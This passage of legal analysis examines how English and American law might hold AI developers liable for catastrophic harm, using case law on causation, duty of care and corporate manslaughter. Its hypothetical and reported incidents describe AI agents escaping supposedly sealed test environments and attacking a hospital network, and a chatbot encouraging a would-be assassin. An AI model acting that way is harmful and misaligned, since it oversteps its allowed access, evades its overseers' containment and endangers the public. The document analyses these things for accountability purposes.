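Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict civil liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks ordinary negligence claims will not make developers careful enough. The injured person has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution. Courts in negligence cases also seldom ask whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all.

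American law has a stricter rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. An activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Anyone who carries it on must pay for the physical harm it causes, however careful they were. Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying frontier models, the most capable ones, as abnormally dangerous. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a sceptic could object that the activity is in common use, but only a handful of companies train the models behind them.

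English courts would have more difficulty. Their nearest rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. It applies to dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and senior judges have said it does not cover personal injury. Parliament would have to create the liability, as it did for nuclear sites in 1965.

Weil's most original proposal deals with harm too great for any company to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. The expected cost to society is £1 billion. A developer worth £100 billion can pay no more than that, so its own expected cost is only £100 million, and it has no financial reason to take account of the other £900 million. Suppose the release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that the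 company could pay for. If a court added £9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected cost would rise by the missing £900 million. Weil would allow this even without malice or recklessness. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow situations, so this too would need legislation. Weil would also let governments require developers to carry insurance.

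The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, turns part of this thinking into a model bill for American legislatures in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as the death of at least 100 people, serious injury to at least 500, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or property damage of at least $1 billion. The harm could result from a single event or add up over any 12 months.

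The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to do such harm. Businesses that build on a model, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and a developer could not shift the cost to them by contract. The developer also could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. If it published a model for anyone to download, it would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or by modified versions of it. Victims could sue, alone or in groups, for up to six years after discovering their injury. State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties.

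### Compensation and condemnation

Damages compensate people without condemning anyone. The Law Commissions wrote in their 2018 paper that if a developer had faked its safety tests and someone died, a civil claim might not satisfy the family's sense of injustice. Strict liability makes the problem worse, because a careful developer and a reckless one would owe the same sum for the same harm, and the judgment need not record whether the defendant was careful or reckless. An insurer may pay the damages, and many claims settle privately.

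Supporters of strict liability can answer that having to prove fault makes criminal cases slow and rare, and that an offence condemns nobody if prosecutors cannot prove it. The Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for victims because the developer holds the evidence. Slabe reversed the burden of proof for the same reason. Under the institute's bill, claimants would have to prove only the harm and whose model caused it. They would not need a prosecutor's consent, which they would need to bring a charge of corporate manslaughter.

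British law on driverless cars suggests that a legislature can combine civil and criminal liability. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and may then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separately makes it a crime for companies to lie about safety. The injured do not have to wait for a criminal trial, and prosecutors can concentrate on the small number of companies that deserve condemnation. In the United States, several senators from both parties want AI companies to face both civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

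Insurance makes the British arrangement work for cars, because an insurer can afford to pay for one crash. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that an AI failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. If that is right, many victims of a catastrophe would win their cases but receive only a fraction of what they were owed. Strict liability would then work mainly as a deterrent, and it would deter a company less the closer that company was to bankruptcy.

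### The three versions under both answers

In version 1, prosecutors relying on section 3 of the 1974 Act would not have to prove that the developer caused the deaths, only that the way it ran its business exposed the patients to a real risk. A court would have to accept that a danger created partly by a stranger's crime could count as such a risk. The developer would then have to prove that stronger safeguards were not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult because its own safety staff had asked for them.

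The families' civil claims would be uncertain. Forty deaths are well short of the model bill's threshold of 100, so the families would have to show that disabling a hospital network was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or that the model had done enough other damage in the same 12 months. Weil's approach has no such threshold, but courts would have to adopt it first.

Version 2 closely resembles the Science Museum case. The developer kept something dangerous on its premises without adequate safeguards against its escape, and could be convicted for that even if it had not escaped. In a civil claim, the model bill would prevent the developer from blaming the agent. However, a drafter should make clear that the bill covers internal tests, because the institute describes its target as companies that "develop and release" powerful systems.

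In version 3 the hospital's engineers stop the attack. This doesn't affect the developer's guilt under section 3, because it commits the offence as soon as it exposes patients to the risk. Civil liability, however, requires damage, and there is almost none. The hospital might recover the cost of its engineers' time, if a court allowed a claim for that kind of loss. A judge who agreed with Weil could then add punitive damages for the catastrophe the engineers prevented, but only if that claim succeeded.

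## Whether the developer caused the deaths

Corporate manslaughter requires a duty of care to the patients who died and proof that the way the developer ran its activities caused their deaths. Slabe's offence and section 3 of the 1974 Act require less, so the same facts can lead to different verdicts. They probably would in version 1, where a criminal carries out the attack.

### Duties to guard against other people's crimes

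The 2007 Act takes its duty of care from the law of negligence, which seldom holds anyone liable for a stranger's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders started a fire in a disused cinema that a company had bought, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable to the neighbours, because it had no reason to expect a fire. But Lord Goff listed exceptions to the general rule, three of which might help the patients' families.

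One exception, which courts read narrowly, covers a defendant who has assumed responsibility for the victim's safety. In *Michael* (2015), a woman rang 999 to say that her former partner was threatening her, and he killed her before the police arrived. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the police had not assumed responsibility for her merely by taking the call. Patients who have never heard of the developer have a much weaker claim than she had. The exception might apply if the developer had sold the hospital a security service.

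Another exception covers a defendant who has control over the wrongdoer. In *Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, escaped from an island while the officers in charge slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty. Lord Diplock limited the duty to people whose property was near enough for the escaping boys to be likely to steal or damage it. A developer can monitor users of a model on its own servers and close their accounts, but it has much less control over them than a prison has over its inmates. Physical nearness also doesn't identify a hacker's likely victims, because a hacker can attack a hospital from far away.

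The exception for creating a source of danger fits best. Lord Goff's example was a man known to store fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, where some boys get in and burn down the house next door. In *Hartwell* (2004), police in the British Virgin Islands gave a constable access to a gun although they had reason to doubt he was fit to have one. He left his post and opened fire in a bar, wounding a tourist. The Privy Council held that the police owed a duty to the public at large. But in *Topp* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key inside, and a thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed her no duty.

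The outcome in version 1 could depend on whether a judge thinks the model is more like the gun or the minibus. The model is very good at breaking into networks, and the developer's staff warned that it could do serious damage, which makes it more like the gun. However, most of its users do lawful work, and the developer knows almost nothing about them, whereas the police in *Hartwell* knew the constable.

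*Robinson* (2018) would help the prosecution. Police officers tried to arrest a drug dealer on a busy street in Huddersfield, and in the struggle the men fell on a 76-year-old passer-by. The Supreme Court held that the officers owed her a duty of care because they had created the danger by starting the arrest when the dealer was likely to resist. A developer that releases a dangerous model has also acted, unlike a bystander who fails to help. A judge could find a duty on this basis, but only by extending the case law.

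Version 2 needs none of these exceptions. The developer's own software does the damage while the developer is using it, and anyone whose actions could foreseeably injure others ordinarily owes them a duty of care. That includes patients who never used the model, just as a lorry driver's duty includes pedestrians who did not hire the lorry.

### A free choice breaks the chain

Parliament did not define "causes" in the 2007 Act, so the ordinary criminal rules apply, and the developer's management failure must be more than a minimal cause of the deaths. The main obstacle in version 1 is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because an adult who makes a free, deliberate and informed choice is the legal cause of what follows.

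The Court of Appeal set out the theory behind this rule in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that persuading someone to do a thing doesn't cause him to do it in the sense that a stove causes a kettle to boil. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied the rule to a second person who "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" without acting in concert with the first person. The criminal in version 1 fits this description because he knows what the model can do, chooses to attack the hospital, and has no arrangement with the developer.

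The rule can protect even someone who assaulted the victim. According to *R v Andrew Paul Rafferty* (2007), a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, Rafferty assaulted a man and left, and his co-defendants then drowned the man. The appeal judges quashed Rafferty's manslaughter conviction because the drowning was a new act, fundamentally different from anything he had contemplated.

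Benjamin Field's case concerned what counts as an "informed" decision. He had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old lecturer, and stood to inherit from him. Farquhar died after drinking whisky and taking a sedative called Dalmane. The judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink would break the chain of causation only if he knew that Field meant the whisky to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 2026.

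Prosecutors appealed, and the issues in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. On 2 December the justices agreed that the jury directions were wrong in law, and Field now faces a retrial. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports that whether a drinker's choice is informed does not depend on the intention of the person who pours the drink. "Only acts done in furtherance of intentions have physical consequences", Lord Leggatt said.

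This suggests that a developer's greed would not stop a user's choice from being informed, but the user's ignorance of facts about the product might. The Court of Appeal pointed out that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the Dalmane, Farquhar's decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the drug made the whisky much more dangerous. Similarly, a customer who runs a model without knowing about its worst test results has not made an informed choice about the danger. This doesn't apply to the criminal in version 1, who is attracted by the danger.

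Prosecutors would have two replies. The first relies on *Evans* (2009), in which a young woman supplied heroin to her half-sister, who injected herself and fell ill. Evans stayed with her but did not call for help, and the half-sister died. The Court of Appeal upheld Evans's manslaughter conviction because she had helped to create a situation that she knew or should have known was life-threatening, and so had to take reasonable steps to save her half-sister. If the developer saw signs on its servers of the criminal's attack and did nothing, prosecutors could argue that this failure, which came after the criminal's choice, caused the deaths.

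The other reply is that some duties exist to protect people from deliberate wrongs. In 2000, a cellmate murdered Zahid Mubarek at Feltham young offender institution. The 2007 Act covers duties to prisoners, and it would be strange if it could never apply to a killing like that because the killer acted freely. This is a good argument about prisons, where the organisation chooses who shares a cell, but it is weaker for a developer whose duty to strangers is in doubt.

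### The unlocked tap

Pollution law takes a different approach. Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into the River Ebbw Fach in Wales. The outlet tap had no lock, and on 20 March 1995 an unknown person opened it and emptied the tank into the yard, according to Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*. A wall around the tank would have contained the spill, but the company had bypassed it with an extension pipe, according to *Environment Agency (Formerly National Rivers Authority) (Respondent) v. Empress Car Co* (1998) in InforMEA's environmental law database.

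In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, the House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the answer to a causation question depends on the rule by which the law attributes responsibility. He gave the example of a man whose car radio is stolen. A criminal court says that the thief caused the loss, but the man's wife, annoyed because it keeps happening, says that he caused it by leaving the radio in the car. Each answer is right for its purpose. Parliament wanted companies that keep polluting substances to prevent escapes. According to the InforMEA summary, someone else's act therefore does not excuse such a company if it is a matter of ordinary occurrence, and only an extraordinary act or event does.

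A court had reached the opposite result in 1971 on very similar facts, in a case where an intruder opened the unlocked valve of a firm's oil tank at night. In *Alphacell Ltd v Woodward* the following year, the House of Lords said this decision did not mean a third party's act always breaks the chain of causation.

If the *Empress Car* test applied to version 1, the developer would probably lose. Criminals attack hospital networks often enough that such attacks are an ordinary danger, and the WannaCry attack disrupted much of the NHS in 2017. The developer could argue that an attack that kills forty people is extraordinary, but the test concerns the kind of act, and a vandal who opens a tap may also do much more damage than anyone would expect.

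In *Kennedy*, the Lords declined to apply the reasoning in *Empress Car*, though they did not doubt that pollution decision. Lord Bingham observed that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept". In *Hughes* (2013), which the Court of Appeal also quoted, the Supreme Court said that Parliament may choose different causal rules for different offences, but it read the particular offence narrowly. It held that an uninsured driver who had done nothing wrong at the wheel had not caused the death of another driver, who had taken heroin and driven across the road into him.

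For corporate manslaughter, a court would have to choose between the two approaches. Like the pollution offence, corporate manslaughter punishes an organisation for bad precautions, but it also carries the name and stigma of a homicide. *Kennedy* was a manslaughter case, and judges usually resolve doubts about serious crimes in the defendant's favour. *Kennedy* would therefore probably apply in version 1 unless Parliament provides otherwise.

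### Would better safeguards have saved the patients?

Even if the criminal's choice does not break the chain, prosecutors must prove that the patients would have lived if the developer had behaved properly. In *Broughton* (2020), a man gave his girlfriend a drug at a music festival and did not get her medical help in time. An expert thought she would have had a 90 per cent chance of survival with prompt treatment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because that left reasonable doubt about whether she would have lived.

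In version 1 the developer would say that the criminal could have got round stronger safeguards or used another company's model. Prosecutors would have to rule out those possibilities, perhaps by showing that no other model available at the time could have served the same purpose. In version 2 they need only point out that the agent could not have reached the hospital if the developer had cut the model off from the internet during the test.

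In *Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist, for gross negligence manslaughter. She had not properly examined the backs of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, and a proper examination would have revealed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. The court held that a reasonable person must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death from what was known at the time of the breach, excluding what she would have learned from a proper examination.

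This rule could reward an AI developer for not testing its model. If the developer never checks whether the model can shut down a hospital, a manager on trial for manslaughter can say that no risk of death was obvious from what anyone knew. Parliament did not write the *Rose* requirement into the 2007 Act, although section 8 requires jurors to consider how much risk of death any breach of health and safety law posed. A defence lawyer would still use the argument to suggest that the breach was not gross. The staff's written warnings of the danger make that argument harder to use here, but they mentioned "serious damage", which the defence could say meant damage to computers.

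### Can an AI agent break the chain?

In version 2, only the agent, which planned and carried out the attack, stands between the developer and the deaths. If the agent were a person, the developer would argue that it had made a free and deliberate choice. But the *Kennedy* rule protects the choices of adults of sound mind, and an AI system is not a person in law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a philosophical reason for the same conclusion. It argues that AI systems can cause harm but are "non-voluntary actors" because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The criminal law assumes that people have free will and makes no such assumption about software, although some philosophers might say that human beings are in much the same position.

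A defendant can be held to have caused a death even when someone not fully responsible for their actions carried out the final act. In *Michael* (1840), which is not the case about the 999 call, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby, pretending it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder. Since the child's act did not break the chain of causation, a court is unlikely to accept that a computer program's act breaks the chain between a company's conduct and a death.

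The developer's better argument is that the agent's behaviour was like a freak event. If an attacker leaves his victim unconscious on a beach and the victim drowns when the tide comes in, the attacker has caused the death, since tides come in every day. He would not have caused it if the victim had been killed by lightning. Sachoulidou warns that an AI system's unpredictable behaviour can make the causal link hard to establish, or even show that there was none. She would rather accept a gap in responsibility than convict people on an over-simplified view of causation. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the phrase "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee.

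This worry is reasonable for the first accident of a new kind. It is less persuasive when a model breaks into a network while the developer is testing its ability to do so. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone foresaw the route the agent would take or the hospital it would reach. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also makes it harder for any developer to call such an escape extraordinary.

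The absence of a human killer in Version 2, where forty people die, helps prosecutors. No one's free choice breaks the chain of causation, the developer's duty does not depend on an exception, and the missing precaution is easy to identify. Lawmakers could accidentally weaken this case by giving AI systems legal personality, because developers could then argue that another legal person had done the killing. Diamantis's proposal avoids this problem by treating the system as the company's employee.

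An agent could also bring a human back into the chain. Krook describes agents that hire people through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. Suppose the agent in version 2 pays a courier to plug a device into a hospital computer. If the courier thinks it is a routine repair, his act does not break the chain, just as the child's did not. If he knows what the device is for, he has chosen to attack the hospital, and under *Kennedy* that choice might break the chain and protect the developer.

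### Helping instead of causing

Slabe's offence would also cover a system that "materially" assists or encourages harm, and this wording avoids the *Kennedy* problem. Assisting a crime requires someone else to commit it, so that person's free choice is no longer an objection. Andrew Simester, whose work the Court of Appeal discussed in *Field*, argues that the law should hold people who help others do wrong liable as accomplices, without pretending that they did it themselves. However, an accomplice must normally intend to help, and Slabe's offence would not require that.

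Much would then depend on the meaning of "materially". In the law of negligence, a material contribution is one that is more than negligible. In *Bonnington Castings* (1956), a worker recovered damages for lung disease although only some of the dust he had breathed was his employer's fault. On that reading, the word might cover a chatbot that explained to the criminal how hospital networks usually work, although he could have learned the same from a textbook. A better test would be whether the model made the attack significantly easier, quicker or more destructive than other tools available to him would have. Prosecutors would still have to make a comparison, as in *Broughton*, but they would not have to prove that the patients would certainly have lived.

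Encouragement is harder to measure. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise". According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what Chail did, but reached no conclusion on whether the AI was culpable. English law treats even a few approving words as encouragement when one person intends to encourage another's crime. If an offence kept that low threshold but didn't require intention, a developer would have to justify its precautions whenever a chatbot flattered a violent user. The word "materially" would therefore have to exclude trivial cases.

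An offence of assisting would not cover version 2, where the model does the harm itself, so a statute needs to cover both causing and assisting.

### The developer, the business and the user

Another company often stands between the developer and the user. Suppose a software firm builds a network-maintenance product on the developer's model and sells it to the hospital. An engineer there asks the product to tidy up some old accounts, and it shuts down the whole system. The engineer gave a lawful instruction and had no idea what would follow, so his act does not break the chain of causation. But both companies may have been at fault, and each will probably blame the other.

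More than one party can be convicted over the same death. Porter and colleagues point out that someone can be causally responsible for an event without being its most important cause. Another party's later negligence seldom relieves the first wrongdoer of responsibility. In *Cheshire* (1991), a man shot another, and negligent hospital treatment contributed to the victim's death two months later. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. The developer therefore could not rely on the firm's poor testing or the hospital's missing backups unless these were so powerful a cause of the deaths, and so independent of its own failure, that its failure hardly mattered.

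Causation also depends on what the developer told the firm. If the developer hid its safety staff's warnings, the firm did not make an informed choice, and the chain of causation from the developer to the deaths is intact. If the developer passed the warnings on and the firm removed the safeguards to make the product work faster, the firm looks much more like the free and informed actor in *Kennedy*. This gives developers a good reason to disclose dangers to their customers, but it may also tempt them to send long lists of warnings that nobody reads, to shift the blame.

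Krook instead proposes strict liability for users who run commonly known risks, and offences based on intent for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. His scheme usefully makes each party answerable, but strict criminal liability for ordinary users seems harsh, since the hospital engineer might be guilty even though he had done nothing unusual.

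### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, and cannot withdraw them afterwards. A user can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, then pass it on.

This makes a conviction harder in some ways. The developer cannot stop an attack once it has begun, so the argument from *Evans* fails. The chain of causation may include two free choices, one by the person who removed the safeguards and one by the criminal who used the modified model. Prosecutors may not have a log showing which model the criminal used.

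Publishing a model's weights also makes the case simpler in one way, because everything depends on the decision to publish. The developer knew that publication was irreversible and that someone would probably strip out the safeguards. Under the *Empress Car* test, that act is hardly extraordinary, because everyone expects it. The developer is like a company that has taken the tap off its diesel tank and left the yard. But publication benefits researchers and small businesses, so society would give up much more by preventing it than by keeping diesel out of rivers.

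### What a statute would have to say

Parliament could settle the question of duty by making developers owe a duty of care to anyone their models might foreseeably kill or injure, including through a criminal's misuse. It would also have to add that duty to section 2 of the 2007 Act. Or it could drop the duty requirement, as MPs proposed in 2005 and as Slabe's offence does. That would be simpler in a separate AI offence, where the definition of the harm could limit liability instead.

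A drafter could start with the Law Commission's 1996 draft Bill, which provided that a management failure could be a cause of death even if the immediate cause was an individual's act or omission. Parliament left this out of the 2007 Act. The draft Bill's wording leaves some doubt about deliberate crimes, so a new clause should mention them and excuse the developer only if the crime was extraordinary. The statute should also provide that an AI system's conduct never breaks the chain of causation by itself, but let a company argue that nobody could have foreseen that kind of event.

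Family violence law offers a precedent for dividing blame among several companies. When a child or vulnerable adult dies or suffers serious harm at home, prosecutors often cannot prove which member of the household was responsible. Section 5 of the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004 therefore created an offence of causing or allowing the harm, which the UK Supreme Court considered in *R v Sheikh and others* (2026). Prosecutors need not prove whether a defendant caused the harm or allowed it. But a person who only allowed it is guilty only if they should have known of the risk, failed to take reasonable steps, and should have foreseen the kind of circumstances in which the harm happened. A similar offence covering the developer and the firm that built on its model would stop each from avoiding liability by blaming the other.

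For downloadable models, the statute would have to set the date as of which a court judges the developer's precautions. The day of publication is the only fair choice, since the developer can do little afterwards except warn people. The statute would also need a time limit, such as the five years in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, and a rule on how much someone else can change a model before it stops being the original developer's.

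## What counts as gross or reasonable when AI safety practice is unsettled

Once prosecutors have linked the developer to the deaths, jurors need a standard for judging whether its breach was gross or its precautions reasonable. Standards for railways and builders developed over generations of accidents, inspections and rulebooks, but AI companies have published safety rules for their most capable models only since 2023.

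### What section 8 tells the jury

Once the judge has ruled that the organisation owed the dead person a duty of care, section 8 of the 2007 Act requires the jury to consider whether the organisation broke any relevant health and safety legislation and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices inside the organisation were likely to have encouraged the failure or tolerance of it. They may take account of official health and safety guidance and, under section 8(4), anything else they think relevant.

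Britain has no safety regulations written for AI models, so prosecutors would have to start from the general duty in section 3 of the 1974 Act not to expose people to risk. They would need to establish a breach of that duty to rely on the attitudes factor in section 8 of the 2007 Act, which covers only attitudes connected to a breach of health and safety legislation. Otherwise, jurors could consider a habit of rushing releases only under section 8(4). An employer prosecuted for a health and safety offence must prove it did everything reasonably practicable, but on a charge of manslaughter alone, prosecutors might have to prove that it did not. They would probably charge both offences anyway, which the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on corporate manslaughter says is often appropriate.

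The Act defines guidance narrowly, as a code, manual or similar publication from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation, such as the Health and Safety Executive. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not enforce that legislation, so its publications probably don't count. A developer's own safety policy clearly doesn't count. Foreign AI laws are not health and safety legislation under the Act, because its definition covers only legislation made in the United Kingdom.

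Prosecutors could still put all of this material before the jury. Their guidance lists a near miss, cost cutting and a failure to follow the organisation's own written procedures as examples of evidence that may be relevant under section 8(4). But jurors are free to ignore such evidence, whereas they must consider a breach of British safety law. Even official guidance carries limited weight, since it is not an authoritative statement of the standards required, according to the Act's explanatory notes.

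Expert witnesses would have to fill much of the gap. Prosecutors often call one expert on the activity that killed someone and another on how the organisation managed safety generally. Neither may simply tell the jury that the failings were gross. In an AI case, the experts on the activity might disagree about how strong a model's safeguards should be, but the experts on safety management would face familiar questions, such as who should receive a written warning, who should answer it and who should have the power to stop a test. Much of the evidence in the invented case concerns safety management.

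### What a jury could compare a developer with

The obvious starting point is the safety frameworks that developers publish. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, issued the first in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. A typical framework lists the dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will apply if it does.

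These documents would fit the invented case badly because they were written with larger disasters in view. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and forty deaths in a hospital are far below that scale. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework treated cybersecurity as a separate category. Two developers could therefore run the same badly isolated test, with only one of them breaking its own rules.

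Parts of the Anthropic policy would still help prosecutors in version 2, where the developer's own agent attacks the hospital. Prosecutors could point out that one leading company had already recommended monitoring or restricting what AI systems do inside the company.

Legislators have begun to make safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so.

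A jury in London could treat these rules as evidence of what responsible developers do. The rules mostly regulate how a company plans and reports and leave it to choose its own level of safety, so a developer might comply fully and still have done very little. They would therefore be more useful against a company that broke them than in defence of one that complied. Slabe cites an analysis by the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

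Government evaluations would mainly show what the developer knew. If official testers had warned before release that the model could take over a hospital's network, the developer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence for the defence, because a model may do things after release that it did not do in a short test.

The incidents of 2026 probably offer the clearest standard. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three unnoticed intrusions from test environments that staff had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. A developer running a hacking test in spring 2026 could have called an escape a theoretical danger, but by December that was no longer true. Checking that a test environment is sealed is inexpensive and doesn't depend on unsettled science. Ignoring these lessons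 would also count against a convicted developer at sentencing, because a draft Sentencing Council guideline treated a failure to heed warnings, including those from employees, as making the offence more serious.

### A company that breaks its own rules

Breaches of a developer's own safety policy can take different forms. In October 2024, Anthropic listed in its policy's change log how it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have made the model look less capable than it was. The company judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk to safety.

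A jury would have little reason to care about the three-day delay, but the weak tests might matter a great deal if the ability they missed later led to a death. How much a broken rule counts should depend on whether it was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened, and on how much difference following it would have made. In the invented case, breaking a rule against weakening safeguards without a written answer to safety staff would be much better evidence than missing a deadline.

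Judging a company by its own rules discourages it from writing precise ones, because the more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that the company broke it. A lawyer advising a developer would prefer a promise of "appropriate safeguards" to a list of specific ones, and a company with no safety framework would have no promises to break. Laws like California's partly address this by requiring the largest developers to have a framework.

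### A company that weakens its rules first

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a policy that dropped this commitment, though it kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit.

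Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

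Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, made the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive, though they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

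Suppose the developer in the invented case had made a similar change shortly before releasing its model. Neither type of offence depends on whether a company kept its promises, so withdrawing the promise would not settle whether the developer was liable. Prosecutors could use the old policy to show what the company had once thought necessary, and the revision to show that senior people had considered the danger. Evidence that they had would help prove the senior management element of corporate manslaughter.

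The company's reasons would then matter a lot. Replacing a safeguard that testing had shown to be useless is good management, but removing one because the new model could not meet it in time for the launch is close to the conduct the 2007 Act was written for. The argument about competitors is a serious policy argument, but it is harder to assess because it depends on what the whole industry would do over several years, which a jury has no good way to test. It also wouldn't explain why a company left a hacking test connected to the internet, since sealing the test would put it at almost no disadvantage to competitors.

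Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do alone and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. If the company in the hypothetical case had a similar document, prosecutors could read the more demanding industry list to the jury as the company's own account of what safety required. The company could fairly reply that the list describes joint action, which it could not take by itself. A more secretive competitor that published no such list would not have to answer this argument.

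### An industry that does too little

If every leading developer takes the same inadequate precautions, a defendant will say that it did what everyone does. In the civil law of negligence, following common practice is good but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. In *Edward Wong Finance* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong followed an almost universal local practice by handing over a lender's money before receiving the property documents, and the seller's solicitor absconded with it. The Privy Council held that they were negligent because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it.

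The 2007 Act leaves room for the same reasoning, because its test is what can reasonably be expected rather than what is usual. The section 8 factor on accepted practices concerns practices "within the organisation", and it treats them as a reason for blame.

A gross breach must fall "far below" that standard, and judges often explain the test to juries in the older language of manslaughter, such as "truly, exceptionally bad". Jurors who have heard that five other companies would have done the same thing may be reluctant to describe the defendant's conduct that way. A conviction would be realistic only where the missing precaution was as cheap and obvious as the one in *Edward Wong*. A failure-to-prevent offence would put more pressure on a lax industry, since the company would have to persuade the jury that the common practice was reasonable.

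### What the Skansen jury rejected

Juries have had little chance to decide what counts as adequate procedures. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) describes the case of Skansen Interiors, the first company to plead not guilty to failing to prevent bribery and argue that its procedures were adequate. The offence had been in force for more than six years by then.

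Skansen was an office refurbishment company with about 30 staff, who worked in one open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts in London worth £6 million, and it paid £10,000 to a project manager at the firm running the tender, disguising the money as fees for surveys and drawings. A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, grew suspicious and started an investigation. He stopped a further payment of £29,000, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police. The company handed over its documents, including legally privileged ones, but the police later charged it.

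Skansen's solicitors set out its defence in CMS's *The jury is out on compliance in the first test*. The company argued that such a small, local business did not need elaborate controls, and that staff did not need a detailed policy to tell them not to pay bribes. It had general policies on honesty, one of them laminated and stuck to the office walls. Several people had to approve each invoice, and the contracts prohibited bribery. The company had also stopped the largest payment, which it offered as proof that its controls worked.

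The prosecution replied that Skansen had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act. Nobody was responsible for preventing bribery, there was no training, and the company could not show that staff had read the policies on its server. The jury convicted in February 2018. Skansen was dormant by then and had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

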